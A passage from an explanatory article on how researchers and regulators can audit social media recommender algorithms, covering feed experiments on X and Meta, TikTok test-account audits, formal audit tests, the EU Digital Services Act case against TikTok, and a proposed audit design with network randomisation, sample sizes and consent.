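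Critics questioned whether researchers could be fully independent while relying on Meta's cooperation. Michael Wagner, an outside observer of the project, called the arrangement "independence by permission". In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues argued that Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's ranking during the study in ways that reduced misinformation. If so, the researchers compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less misinformation than usual. The null result would still be valid for those weeks but a poor guide to the effects of Facebook's usual ranking.

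The X experiment suggests another interpretation of the Meta results. The Meta researchers tested only what happened when existing users of the algorithm stopped using it, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they switched the algorithm off on X. The algorithm's earlier influence could have survived on Facebook and Instagram through the accounts people followed. Nobody has shown that it did, because the Meta studies did not switch the algorithm on for people who had been without it. Facebook and X also differ in their content and in how people use them.

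Studies in which people stopped using Facebook provide indirect support. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment that reduced political polarization. Another, in 2020, reduced reported net votes for Trump, though the result did not meet the threshold its researchers had set in advance. Leaving the platform removes posts from followed accounts as well as the algorithm's additions, so it should have an effect even if new follows preserve the algorithm's influence. But people who leave Facebook also spend their time differently and get their news elsewhere, which could explain the results.

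### Which assumptions real feeds break

The simplest averaging models assume that the weights and the algorithm stay fixed, that one number can represent a person's opinion, that everyone responds alike, and that no news arrives from outside. The experiments cast doubt on all these assumptions, but the consequences differ from one assumption to another.

| Assumption | Evidence against it | What happens to the prediction |
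|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | The algorithm changed whom X users followed | Switching off may not undo switching on |
| Fixed algorithm | Platforms change their rankings | Estimates blur, and a forecast can reverse if the feed changes sides |
| A single opinion | Policy attitudes moved but partisanship did not | The estimate depends on the question |
| Uniform users | The effects on X came mainly from Republicans and Independents | The prediction about who moves most can reverse |
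| No outside news | Studies took place during major political events | A randomised comparison blurs, and a before-and-after comparison can reverse |

New follows could even make switching the algorithm off move someone further in the direction the feed had pushed them. In the example, Ana had an opinion of 0.48 with the algorithm on. If the algorithm had been mixing the activist's posts with a lot of entertainment, the chronological feed might show her more of them. If that raised the activist's weight from 0.12 to 0.20, her opinion would rise to 0.50. There is no clear sign that this happens on average on X, but a model with fixed weights would rule it out.

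The assumption of uniform users also leads to a wrong prediction. If everyone gave every post the same weight, the people whose feeds changed most would change their views most. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4% of political content in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one. For Republicans and Independents, the share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. Democrats' views should have moved about twice as far as those of the other group, yet the experiment had little effect on them. Rejection of distant content or biased assimilation would fit this pattern better than a constant weight, although Takács and colleagues' laboratory participants responded to distant opinions. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to test differences between groups reliably, and Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between the parties.

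Changes to the algorithm make it hard to know which feed an estimate describes. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents one such change after the Meta studies. Gauthier and colleagues note that a platform can change its algorithm during an experiment without telling the researchers. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison between the groups, but the result is an average over whatever versions people used. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, quoted in Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*, warn that findings about Twitter from four years earlier might not apply to X. If a change moved the feed's content to the other side of the baseline, even an accurate estimate of the recommender weight could produce a forecast with the wrong sign.

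Measuring opinion with a single number mostly causes an auditor to miss or misdescribe an effect. An auditor who measured only partisanship on X would have found no influence and missed the effect on opinions about Ukraine. Stray and colleagues' participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, but a single score for the gap between the parties counts both changes as less polarization, without distinguishing them.

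Outside news matters less in a randomised experiment, because it reaches both groups. But the algorithm can change how each group hears about it. On X, posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic one, while political activists had a larger share of the algorithmic feed. The investigations into Trump were major news that summer, so some of the measured influence may have come from hearing about the same events from different sources. In a period with less major news, the same algorithm might have had less effect.

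Without a comparison group, outside news could reverse the conclusion. If events moved everyone 0.20 standard deviations in a liberal direction, a feed with a conservative influence of 0.12 would appear to have a liberal influence of 0.08.

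## Audits of what the feed shows

Experiments like those on X need hundreds or thousands of volunteers who let researchers change their feeds. Most auditors use an easier method and record only what a feed shows. In the averaging models, this measures r − b, the gap between recommended and baseline content, but not the recommender weight c.

### Automated test accounts

For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 automated accounts through US servers to see how TikTok's recommendations changed as it learned each account's interests. Each account was programmed to show interest in one divisive topic: the flat-earth conspiracy theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics. All but four favoured one side of their topic. An account first searched for its topic and watched 25 videos that matched its side. Then,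 usually for 15 days, it spent up to an hour a day on the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommended videos.

A language model checked each video's description and audio transcript to determine whether the video matched the account's interests. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest after a second or two. Most accounts responded in the same way to cooking videos, which served as a neutral topic.

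The recommendations depended heavily on the topic. Among accounts that started with only a divisive topic, the eight US politics accounts received 5,117 videos on their topic, the eight flat-earth accounts 735, the vaccination accounts 126 and the climate accounts only six. In the last three groups, cooking videos gradually took over the feed, although the accounts had never searched for them. Popularity alone does not seem to explain the difference, because hashtags about vaccines and US politics are similarly common.

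Accounts on one side of US politics mostly saw videos from that side, with no drift over time. For the four accounts that responded to both sides, the share of political videos opposing right-wing politics rose from about 85% to about 90%. Pecher and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻²² for this imbalance, which overstates the evidence. The test can give such a small value only if it treats many observations of the same four accounts as independent. With one figure per account for each side, the same test could not give a p-value below about 0.03.

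Classification errors also matter more when a topic is rare. The language model identified vaccine videos with 95% accuracy on a hand-labelled sample, and its mistakes were false positives. The eight vaccination accounts probably saw at least 9,000 videos between them. If the model wrongly labelled 1% of these as vaccine videos, those errors would make up most of the 126 it counted. TikTok may therefore have shown even less vaccine content than the count suggests, and the count is weak evidence of which side that content took.

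The audit compares topics with one another and early days with later ones. It has no baseline, such as a feed without personalisation, so it cannot show what difference TikTok's ranking makes. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X showed that an algorithm can lastingly change whom people follow, an effect that the audit's new accounts would miss. And because the accounts' tastes never changed, the audit could not reproduce the closed loop between opinions and recommendations.

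### TikTok audits that disagree

Pecher and colleagues describe earlier audits of TikTok's political content in the US. One study from the 2024 presidential election found that TikTok pushed accounts towards right-leaning content even if they had started with left-leaning videos. Another found a drift towards far-right content that users had not looked for.

TikTok may have changed its algorithm since then, or different videos may have been popular. The researchers also built their accounts differently. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to repeat the same design at intervals, as Pecher and colleagues plan to do. Within their own audit, the accounts that took one side ran in September 2025 and those that responded to both sides ran in January 2026, so the date could explain some of the difference between them.

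Other researchers can use the published code and data to check Pecher and colleagues' calculations, but they cannot recreate TikTok as it was in September 2025. The r that an auditor uses in an averaging model may therefore soon be out of date.

### Reading the published code

Test accounts can reveal that a feed favours certain posts, but not why. The ranking code might explain why, and could also help establish steering, which requires evidence about what the recommender rewards. Audits very rarely inspect source code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one did, and that one did not concern a recommender.

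Bekavac and Mayer examined the code that X published in 2023 and updated in 2025, about 615,000 lines in all. Starting from the finished timeline, they traced each decision back to the components and data that produced it. They also checked that the live system could reach each component, because the release still contains old, unused code. Without this check, they would have counted 36 references to missing parameters in that code as gaps in the current system.

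They sorted the components into four classes:

- **Fully inspectable:** the release contains both the logic and the values it uses.
- **Parameter-dependent:** the logic is visible, but X sets the values elsewhere.
- **Interface only:** the code calls an outside service or a private model.
- **Opaque:** the code mentions the component only by name.

The components that filter and rank posts fell into the last two classes. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, which are points where the live system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. The problem grew in 2025, when X began using its language model Grok to help moderate, label and rank posts. The release does not include Grok's prompts or weights.

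A single missing value can change what users see. The code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a user does not follow by 0.75, but X can override that number in the live system. Suppose a post by Ben, whom Ana follows, scores 0.8, and a post by an activist she does not follow scores 1. The published factor lowers the activist's score to 0.75, so Ben's post ranks first, but a factor of 0.9 would put the activist's post first. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published. Even complete code would show only how X selects posts, not how users respond to them.

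### Decision robustness

Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, try to connect feeds to users' decisions without observing any users. They begin with rules such as "medical advice about COVID-19 should be similar for left- and right-leaning users". An algorithm is decision-robust for two such users if nobody could confidently tell from a person's later decisions which of the two feeds they had seen. This must hold for any decision, from where to eat to whether to get vaccinated.

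The auditor needs only black-box access. Cen and Shah treat a feed as m items drawn independently from a distribution with unknown parameters θ. Because the feed can influence decisions only through its items, decisions cannot distinguish two feeds better than the best test on the items themselves. The auditor therefore estimates the parameters of both feeds, θ̂ and θ̂′, and fails the platform if

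(θ̂ − θ̂′)ᵀ I(θ̂) (θ̂ − θ̂′) ≥ (2/m) χ²_r(1 − α).

Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely each item reveals the parameters. The number of parameters is r, and α is the accepted false-alarm rate. The last factor is the corresponding cutoff of the chi-squared distribution. For large m, the actual false-alarm rate is at most α.

Cen and Shah describe the estimate θ̂ as the belief of the "most gullible user", who believes exactly what the feed suggests. If the items' positions follow a normal distribution with a known spread, this user adopts their average position. In the averaging models, this user gives the recommender a weight of 1. Ordinary users are also influenced by their earlier opinions and their friends, so their opinions usually move much less.

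Cen and colleagues later applied the test to a ranked feed and a baseline feed. For this audit, the platform must also give the auditor black-box access to an algorithm that produces the baseline. The auditor can use invented users, so the audit does not require personal data.

Suppose items have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is 0.01. With 30 items from each feed, the platform fails if the two averages differ by more than 0.13. With 300 items, the limit is 0.04. A platform with a true difference of 0.1 would usually pass with 30 items and almost always fail with 300. Passing therefore means only that the auditor could not detect a difference with that many items, so a regulator would have to specify how many to test.

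The test also becomes more lenient as feeds become more varied. If the standard deviation in both feeds rises to 0.4, the limit for 30 items doubles to 0.27. Cen and Shah see this as an advantage, because it would give platforms a reason to show more diverse content. But a user who averages responds to the average position, however widely the items are spread, so a platform could add posts from both extremes, keep a large gap between the averages and still pass. Cen and colleagues' version also accounts for the baseline feed's spread, which limits how much a platform can gain this way.

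### Averaging the distance over users

Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, drop the assumption that items are independent. In their model, the next item depends on the one before it. Each user u has two tables of transition probabilities, Q_u for the ranked feed and P_u for the baseline feed. Row i of a table gives the probability of each kind of content following content of kind i. For each user, the auditor finds the row in which the two tables differ most, then averages that difference over all N users:

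V = (1/N) Σ_u max_i Σ_j |P_u(i, j) − Q_u(i, j)|.

The platform complies if V is at most ε₁ and violates the rule if V is at least ε₂, where ε₂ > ε₁. The test has no guarantee when V is between the two thresholds, so the auditor does not have to decide borderline cases.

This method can detect repetition that an overall average would hide. Suppose the next video in a baseline feed is always equally likely to be for or against a policy, while the ranked feed repeats the previous video's side 90% of the time. Over a long period, both feeds are half for and half against. But the average run of videos on the same side is two videos long in the baseline feed and ten in the ranked one. The distance between the tables is |0.5 − 0.9| + |0.5 − 0.1| = 0.8.

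Huleihel and Refael's procedure needs a lot of data. The auditor must have both feeds for every user over time, with enough examples of every kind of content in both. Pecher and colleagues' climate accounts received six climate videos in 120 account-days. If the test needed 100 examples from each account, collecting them at that rate would take 2,000 days. An auditor could use broader categories, but would then lose detail. The procedure cannot pass a platform until it has enough data, whereas under decision robustness a platform tends to pass if the auditor has few items.

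In Huleihel and Refael's main example, the baseline feed keeps personalisation and advertising and removes only what serves the platform's own purposes, such as experiments on users. Repetition that comes purely from a user's interests could therefore be part of the baseline and not count as a violation. They had not yet tried the method on real content.

### Worst case or average

The same platform can pass under one approach and fail under the other. If one user in ten receives the repetitive feed above and everyone else receives the baseline, V is 0.08, so the platform passes when ε₁ is 0.1. The platform would fail a test of the most affected user, for whom the distance is 0.8.

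Huleihel and Refael object that anyone could trigger a violation by creating fake accounts that seem more gullible than real people. This is a problem if the auditor searches accounts on the platform for the largest distance. Cen and Shah's most gullible user is a mathematical construction, so fake accounts do not affect it. Huleihel and Refael also argue that a worst-case test would stop users from changing their opinions gradually. But Cen and Shah compare two feeds, so a change that would have happened under both does not count against the platform.

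Their remaining, more persuasive objection is that a hypothetical user who believes everything may be so unrealistic that the auditor raises too many false alarms. Laboratory participants moved only about a fifth of the way towards an opinion they gave their full attention, and a single post in a feed probably moves people far less.

The average has a serious weakness, which Huleihel and Refael acknowledge. A platform could identify a few voters who might decide an election, promote one candidate to them and show everyone else the baseline feed, and the average would barely change.

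In the DeGroot model, a recommender could also exploit this weakness by targeting one influential user. In the earlier example of a leader with many followers, the leader had an influence weight of 0.5 regardless of the number of followers. A feed that raised only the leader's initial opinion by 0.1 would eventually raise everyone's by 0.05, but among ten million users the leader's feed would hardly affect V. An auditor could weight each user's distance by that user's influence weight. This would require knowing the trust matrix, but even a rough measure of who has the most influence might be better than treating all users equally.

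### From exposure to belief

If Ana's belief depends only on her starting opinion and the feeds she has seen, two identical sequences of feeds leave her with identical beliefs. This holds whatever rule she follows, even if the rule doesn't average opinions or its weights change. Huleihel and Refael define a belief this way, as the set of probabilities a user assigns after a particular history of feeds.

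An auditor can rule out direct influence on Ana only if the feeds being compared match in every way that affects her. Two feeds with the same political lean can still differ in tone or sources. On X, for example, the algorithm showed fewer posts from news organisations and more from activists. The rest of Ana's life must also stay the same. Even then, the recommender could still influence her through friends such as Ben. Finding no difference in anyone's feed would rule out both direct influence and this spillover.

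If the feeds differ, the same gap can have very different effects. Suppose a user starts with an opinion of 0.38 and is influenced only by the feed and their own opinion. Every item is at 0.6 in the baseline feed and at 0.65 in the ranked feed. The table shows where the user's opinion ends up.

| How the user responds | Baseline feed | Ranked feed | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feed | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
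| Averages, with c = 0.05 and an anchoring of 0.2 | 0.424 | 0.434 | 0.01 |
| Averages, with no anchoring | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Averages, with a confidence bound of 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.38 | −0.22 |
| Biased assimilation, with b = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the confidence bound, the ranked feed is just outside the bound and has no effect, so the user stays where they are, although the baseline feed would have moved them. With biased assimilation, the tipping point is 0.4 under the baseline feed and 0.35 under the ranked one. The user's opinion is between these values, so the two feeds move them to opposite ends of the scale.

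When the weights are constant, an auditor can put an upper limit on how much ranking changes opinions. If nobody's ranked feed is ever more than 0.05 away from their baseline feed, nobody's opinion can end up more than 0.05 away from where the baseline would have left it. In every round, the difference in a user's opinion is a weighted average of the gap between their feeds, the existing differences in their own and their friends' opinions, and zero for any anchor, none of which exceeds 0.05. The limit holds however strongly users influence one another, but not if the feed changes the weights, as it probably did on X.

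The last two rows are consistent with Cen and Shah's claim that nobody's decisions depend more on the feed than the most gullible user's do, because that guarantee applies only to the number of items tested. A person who scrolls for months sees far more than 30 items, so a difference too small for the auditor to detect can still push that person past a tipping point.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

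The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four articles matter most for audits of recommenders:

- **Article 34** requires platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including effects on civic discourse, elections, public health and minors. It names the design of recommenders as a factor.
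- **Article 35** requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.
- **Article 37** requires platforms to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year.
- **Article 40** lets regulators demand data and explanations of how recommenders work, and gives approved researchers access to non-public data for studying systemic risks.

According to Bekavac and Mayer, Article 40 neither mentions nor excludes source code. Pecher and colleagues argue that the same article permits test accounts that break a platform's terms of service if the research concerns systemic risks.

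In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (6 November 2026), the European Commission preliminarily found under the DSA that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. It also preliminarily found that TikTok's protections were inadequate.

Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos and TikTok's internal documents with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. One official said the investigators had not needed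 the exact algorithm. The European Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which also prevents outside researchers from repeating the tests.

TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). In a longer reply quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), TikTok accused the Commission of distorting how its platform works and said that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms the breach, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

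### Whether the law calls for evidence on beliefs

None of the four articles explicitly requires evidence of what users believe. Article 34 covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so a platform cannot wait for proof of harm before assessing a risk. In the TikTok case, which concerns well-being rather than political opinions, investigators measured exposure and relied on experts to judge what repeated exposure does to people. This suggests that the Commission considers such evidence sufficient. The experts' judgement served the same purpose as the model of the user in the averaging models.

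TikTok's own risk assessment provides much less evidence. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium, partly because of how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. But TikTok's main protection against rabbit holes concerns videos that break no rules, so counting removals doesn't measure whether that protection works. Isola argues that TikTok should measure how often, and for how long, users still receive harmful runs of similar videos, and an exposure audit could do this.

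Measuring exposure may not be enough to assess risks to civic discourse or elections. A platform that claims to have reduced its influence on political opinions could show that its feed has become more balanced, but the table above shows that this may reveal little about opinions. The DSA does not require evidence on beliefs, but such evidence would help a regulator judge how severe the risk is and whether a protection works.

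Article 40 could provide some of the necessary data. Platforms rarely record beliefs, but they run experiments that outsiders cannot. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had made changes to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. Withholding such protection is hard to defend. But if TikTok chose the group at random, its records could show how the changes affected what people watched, and a survey of both groups could have shown whether the changes also affected what people thought.

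## How an audit could test the models' predictions

An effect audit designed to test the averaging models would compare two feeds and also create situations in which the models' predictions differ, for example by stopping a feed after it has run for months. The design proposed below lasts 30 weeks and compares a platform's ranked feed with a baseline feed that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

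### Which opinions to measure, and when

The audit should survey participants on three or four specific issues that the ranked feed covers heavily, because X's algorithm changed views on policy and current events but not partisanship. Combining several questions per issue into one position between 0 and 1 would reduce the random variation in people's answers. The survey should also include an issue that neither feed covers. If opinions on that issue differ between the groups, the cause is probably chance or the survey itself.

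An audit should survey the same people each time, because polling different people can miss large individual shifts, as Lanzetti and colleagues showed. A panel also needs fewer people, because the auditor can adjust for each person's initial opinion. Gauthier and colleagues could not make this adjustment for policy attitudes, which they measured only at the end.

Surveys would take place before the experiment, after 1, 3, 8 and 20 weeks of exposure, and then 3 and 10 weeks after exposure ends. The early ones show how fast opinions move, the one in week 20 shows how far they have moved, and the last two show whether the shift lasts. Answering the same questions seven times could affect people's opinions, so a random subset of the panel should answer only the first survey, the one in week 20 and the last.

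### Strengths, switches and follow lists

Some users would see all the posts that the ranking recommends, some would see a random half of them, and some would see none. Posts from followed accounts would replace the omitted ones. If every recommended post counts equally, the recommender has half as much weight for users who see half the posts as for those who see all of them.

Users would start on either the chronological or the ranked feed, then either stay on it or switch to the other. After 20 weeks, everyone who had switched would return to their original feed, a step the X experiment did not include.

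To test the effect of distance, the auditor would take a separate group of users scattered across the platform and randomly assign each one to see recommended posts either close to their first opinion or far from it. Because these users' friends would keep their usual feeds, the response would come almost entirely from the posts.

Gauthier and colleagues collected lists of followed accounts only once, after the final survey. Weekly lists, starting before the experiment, would show whether people follow new accounts before or after their opinions change. The auditor could also test whether new follows preserve the algorithm's influence. When the ranked feed stops, a random half of its users would get a chronological feed of posts from every account they follow. The other half would get the same kind of feed without the accounts they had followed since the experiment began. If new follows preserve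 the influence, opinions in the second group should move further back toward where they were before the experiment.

### How spillover hides the effect

Suppose everyone starts at 0 and the recommended content is at 1, so that a user's opinion is also the share of the gap they have closed. Anchoring is 0.2 and the recommender weight is 0.05. Users are well mixed, which means that everyone hears the population's average opinion, m. Half of them get the ranked feed, and the others give its weight to their friends. Once opinions settle,

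treated users = 0.05 + 0.75m

untreated users = 0.8m.

Since m is the average of the two groups' opinions, m = 0.025 + 0.775m, which gives m = 0.111. Treated users therefore settle at 0.133 and untreated users at 0.089. The audit would measure a difference of 0.044, but giving everyone the feed would move everyone by 0.2, so the audit would miss more than three quarters of the effect.

*A Design-Based Minimax Theory for Network Experiments* (2026) distinguishes two treatment effects. The global average treatment effect compares treating everyone with treating no one, and is 0.2 here. The direct treatment effect is the effect on one treated person whose neighbours are untreated, and is 0.05. A regulator concerned with a feed that nearly everyone uses needs the global effect, but randomising individuals estimates something close to the direct effect.

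Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014) show in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* that this happens in a family of linear models where a person's outcome is a starting level plus a non-negative contribution from each treated person in the network. Individual randomisation captures only the effect of people's own treatment on them. An averaging model with fixed weights belongs to this family if untreated users see a baseline feed with the same weight as the ranked one. With a baseline feed at 0, the two groups in the example would settle at 0.125 and 0.075.

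Counting each user's treated friends would not be enough. Eckles and colleagues point out that when people respond to one another's behaviour, influence spreads one step further each round and eventually reaches the whole connected network.

### Randomising whole communities

The usual remedy is to assign feeds to whole communities. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) proposed dividing a network into clusters of closely connected people and assigning each cluster a feed at random. If a coin toss decides each person's feed, a user with ten friends has a 1 in 2,048 chance of getting the ranked feed along with all ten. If the coin is tossed for each cluster instead, and the user and those friends belong to only three clusters, the chance is 1 in 8. Many more people then experience something like a full rollout.

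How well this works depends on how much people hear from outside their community. In the table, half the communities get the ranked feed. Users hear a given share of their friends' opinions from their own community and the rest from the population at large.

| Share heard from own community | Treated communities | Untreated communities | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.133 | 0.089 | 0.044 |
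| 40% | 0.142 | 0.077 | 0.065 |
| 80% | 0.165 | 0.047 | 0.118 |
| 95% | 0.187 | 0.017 | 0.170 |
| 100% | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |

Real communities may be closer to the top of the table than the bottom. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a Facebook experiment in which only about 40% of ties were inside clusters. The experiment changed how people could reply to Stories, which are short-lived posts. Even with so few ties inside clusters, randomising by cluster revealed a 6.4% fall in the emoji replies that creators received. Randomising by individual showed no detectable effect, because each creator had viewers in both groups.

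In another Facebook experiment, randomising individual users exaggerated the effect. Facebook promoted job advertisements that had few applicants and counted applications to jobs that had no earlier applicants. The estimated increase in these applications was 71.8% when Facebook randomised users and 49.7% when it randomised commuting zones, because treated users were the first to apply for some jobs that untreated users would otherwise have applied for first. Randomising commuting zones increased the margin of error from 5.1 to 17.8 percentage points.

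Randomising by community therefore reduces bias but also reduces precision. Eckles and colleagues prove that, in the linear models, clustering never produces more bias than individual randomisation. They also simulated networks of 1,000 people with a different, nonlinear rule. Clustering reduced the typical error by about 40% when the network was tightly knit and social influence was fairly strong, but it sometimes increased the error when influence was weak. Larger clusters capture more of the spillover but leave fewer units to randomise. In one simulation in *Low-order outcomes and clustered designs* (2024), the error was lowest with an intermediate number of clusters (20).

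An auditor could instead randomise individuals and analyse only those whose friends mostly received the same feed. Eckles and colleagues tried this, setting the cutoff at three quarters of a person's friends. This method reduced the bias, but so few people qualified that the typical error rose by almost 400% in some settings.

An auditor can also vary the share of treated users from one community to another, which is called a randomised saturation design. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) describes it as a compromise between treating the same share everywhere and treating whole communities. The proposed audit would give the ranked feed to 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the users in each community. The auditor could then measure spillover directly by comparing untreated users in the partly treated communities with users in communities where nobody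 had the feed.

This design can also test whether the weights are constant. If they are, then in an isolated, well-mixed community, giving half the users the full feed should move the average opinion exactly as far as giving everyone the half-strength feed. In the example, both move it by 0.111. With a confidence bound or a tipping point, the two shifts would generally differ.

### How many users the audit needs

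With individual randomisation, the number of users needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. An effect of 0.12, like the one on X, requires about 1,090 users per group. An effect of 0.03, close to the one Stray and colleagues found for their alternative rankings, requires about 17,400.

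If people's answers to the first and last surveys have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answer removes about half the variance, so the audit needs about half as many users. But it has to recruit extra people because some will drop out. Of the 6,043 people who completed Gauthier and colleagues' first survey, 18% did not complete the last.

Randomising by community requires more users than randomising individuals, because members of a community tend to hold similar opinions and each additional member therefore provides less information. If the auditor surveys k people per community, the required number of users is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variation in opinions that lies between communities.

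| Design | Users per group for 0.12 | Users per group for 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,090 | 17,400 |
| Individuals, adjusted for a first survey | 560 | 8,900 |
| Communities of 50, ρ = 0.02 | 2,160 | 34,500 |
| Communities of 50, ρ = 0.05 | 3,760 | 60,200 |

Surveying more people in the same communities soon stops helping. With ρ = 0.05, detecting an effect of 0.12 requires at least 55 communities per group, no matter how many members of each take part. For political opinions ρ could be much higher, since people tend to befriend those who agree with them. *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization* (2020) identifies this kind of similarity as an important source of error and reduces it by drawing the clusters at random instead of using one fixed division. Adjusting for the first survey should help here too, because it removes differences that existed between communities before the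 experiment.

The comparison assumes that both designs measure the same effect, but strong spillover makes the effect look smaller under individual randomisation. In the earlier example, when communities supply 80% of what users hear from friends, randomising by community raises the measured difference from 0.044 to 0.118. The required number of users is inversely proportional to the square of this difference, so it falls by a factor of seven, which more than offsets the extra users needed at either value of ρ in the table. When communities supply 40%, the required number falls by a factor of about two, which roughly offsets the extra users needed at ρ = 0.02 but not at ρ = 0.05.

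Testing whether an effect lasts also requires a large sample. If a shift of 0.12 has faded to 0.06 three weeks after the feed stops, detecting the remaining shift takes four times as many users as detecting the original one.

### What each model predicts

The table gives the predictions for a community in which everyone receives the ranked feed, except for the column on distance, which is about the scattered users. The initial range covers everyone's first opinions and the positions of all the content they see. The row on new follows describes a way the weights may change and can be combined with any other row.

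| Model | Stronger dose | Longer exposure | After switching off | Content further from the user | Beyond the initial range | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging without anchoring | Faster shift, same end point | Shift grows until users reach the content | Shift stays | Shift grows in proportion | Never | Shift levels off far short of the content |
| Anchoring | Larger shift, slightly less than in proportion | Shift levels off early | Shift fades | Shift grows in proportion | Never | Shift stays although nobody's follows changed |
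| Confidence bound | No effect from content beyond the bound | Sudden change if camps come within range | Shift can stay | Shift grows, then drops to zero | Never | Users respond to content at every distance |
| Biased assimilation | Can tip users towards either extreme | Like-minded users drift to an extreme | Shift can stay | Direction depends on the tipping point | Possible | Like-minded groups do not become more extreme |
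| Repulsion | Stronger push from distant posts | Opinions move towards the ends of the scale | Shift can stay | Users approach near content and retreat from distant content | Possible | Distant content attracts users |
| New follows | More new follows, larger shift | Shift grows as follows accumulate | Shift lasts while the follows do | Depends on how users respond to each post | Never | Hiding the newly followed accounts changes nothing |

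Several models allow a shift to last after the feed stops, so a lasting shift alone does not show which model is right. If the shift fades only among users who no longer see the accounts they had newly followed, the new follows are the likely explanation. If it lasts whether or not users still see those accounts, and had kept growing until week 20, averaging without anchoring fits better. If it fades in both cases, users may be anchored, or fixed sources outside the platform may be pulling them back.

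Since hardly anyone on a large platform can leave the initial range, the auditor needs a narrower range for each person. Under simple averaging, Ana's next opinion must lie between the lowest and highest opinions among her own first and current ones, her friends' and those in the posts she saw. Random variation in survey answers will put some people outside their range anyway, so the auditor should test whether this happens more often with the ranked feed than without it.

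The auditor should record numerical predictions before seeing any results. If the audit is too small to detect a shift after the feed stops, failing to find one would not confirm anchoring. To confirm it, the confidence interval has to exclude the shift that the competing model predicts.

### Consent and the ethics of moving beliefs

An audit that detects influence will have changed what some people believe. Gauthier and colleagues obtained approval from a university ethics committee and consent from every participant, whom they paid up to $10. They also compared only feeds that any X user could choose. Users can't choose half-strength feeds or posts selected by distance, so an audit that used these would need a stronger justification.

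Spillover makes consent harder to obtain. In the half-treated example, untreated users' opinions moved two thirds as far as those of treated users, and in a real audit many of the untreated users would not know about the study. Assigning feeds to whole communities also changes the feeds of people who have not volunteered, unless the auditor can recruit groups of friends together.

The auditor should switch the ranked feed on only for volunteers, even if this leaves fewer fully treated communities. Platforms already show ranked feeds to nearly everyone without asking, which is a reasonable defence of taking the ranked feed away from some users for a while. It does not justify imposing it on people who chose the chronological feed, even though their reactions are the most informative.

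The audit could also take easier precautions, such as using only posts that the platform would have recommended anyway, avoiding the weeks before an election, and stopping if an early survey shows a shift above a preset limit. After the last survey, participants could receive an explanation and a list of the accounts they had begun to follow. But nobody can promise them that the effect will wear off. It should if they are anchored, but it may not if they have confidence bounds, and the ethics committee has to decide whether to approve the audit before the results can show which is true.

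### When the platform changes during the test

A platform could easily change its ranking during a 30-week audit. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranked feed during the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023).

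The experiment found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. If the emergency changes caused the whole fall, the ranked feed would normally have had only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. This figure is rough because the two studies measured untrustworthy content differently and did not cover exactly the same periods.

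The auditor can reduce the errors caused by ranking changes by recording samples of both feeds every week. An averaging model's predictions can then use a recommended position r that is set each week from what the feed showed. Starting communities on different dates also helps. A ranking change would then reach them all in the same week but at different stages of exposure, which makes it easier to distinguish from the effect of longer exposure. Neither measure prevents a platform from behaving better because it knows it is being studied, a possibility that Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge.

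### Access to data and feeds

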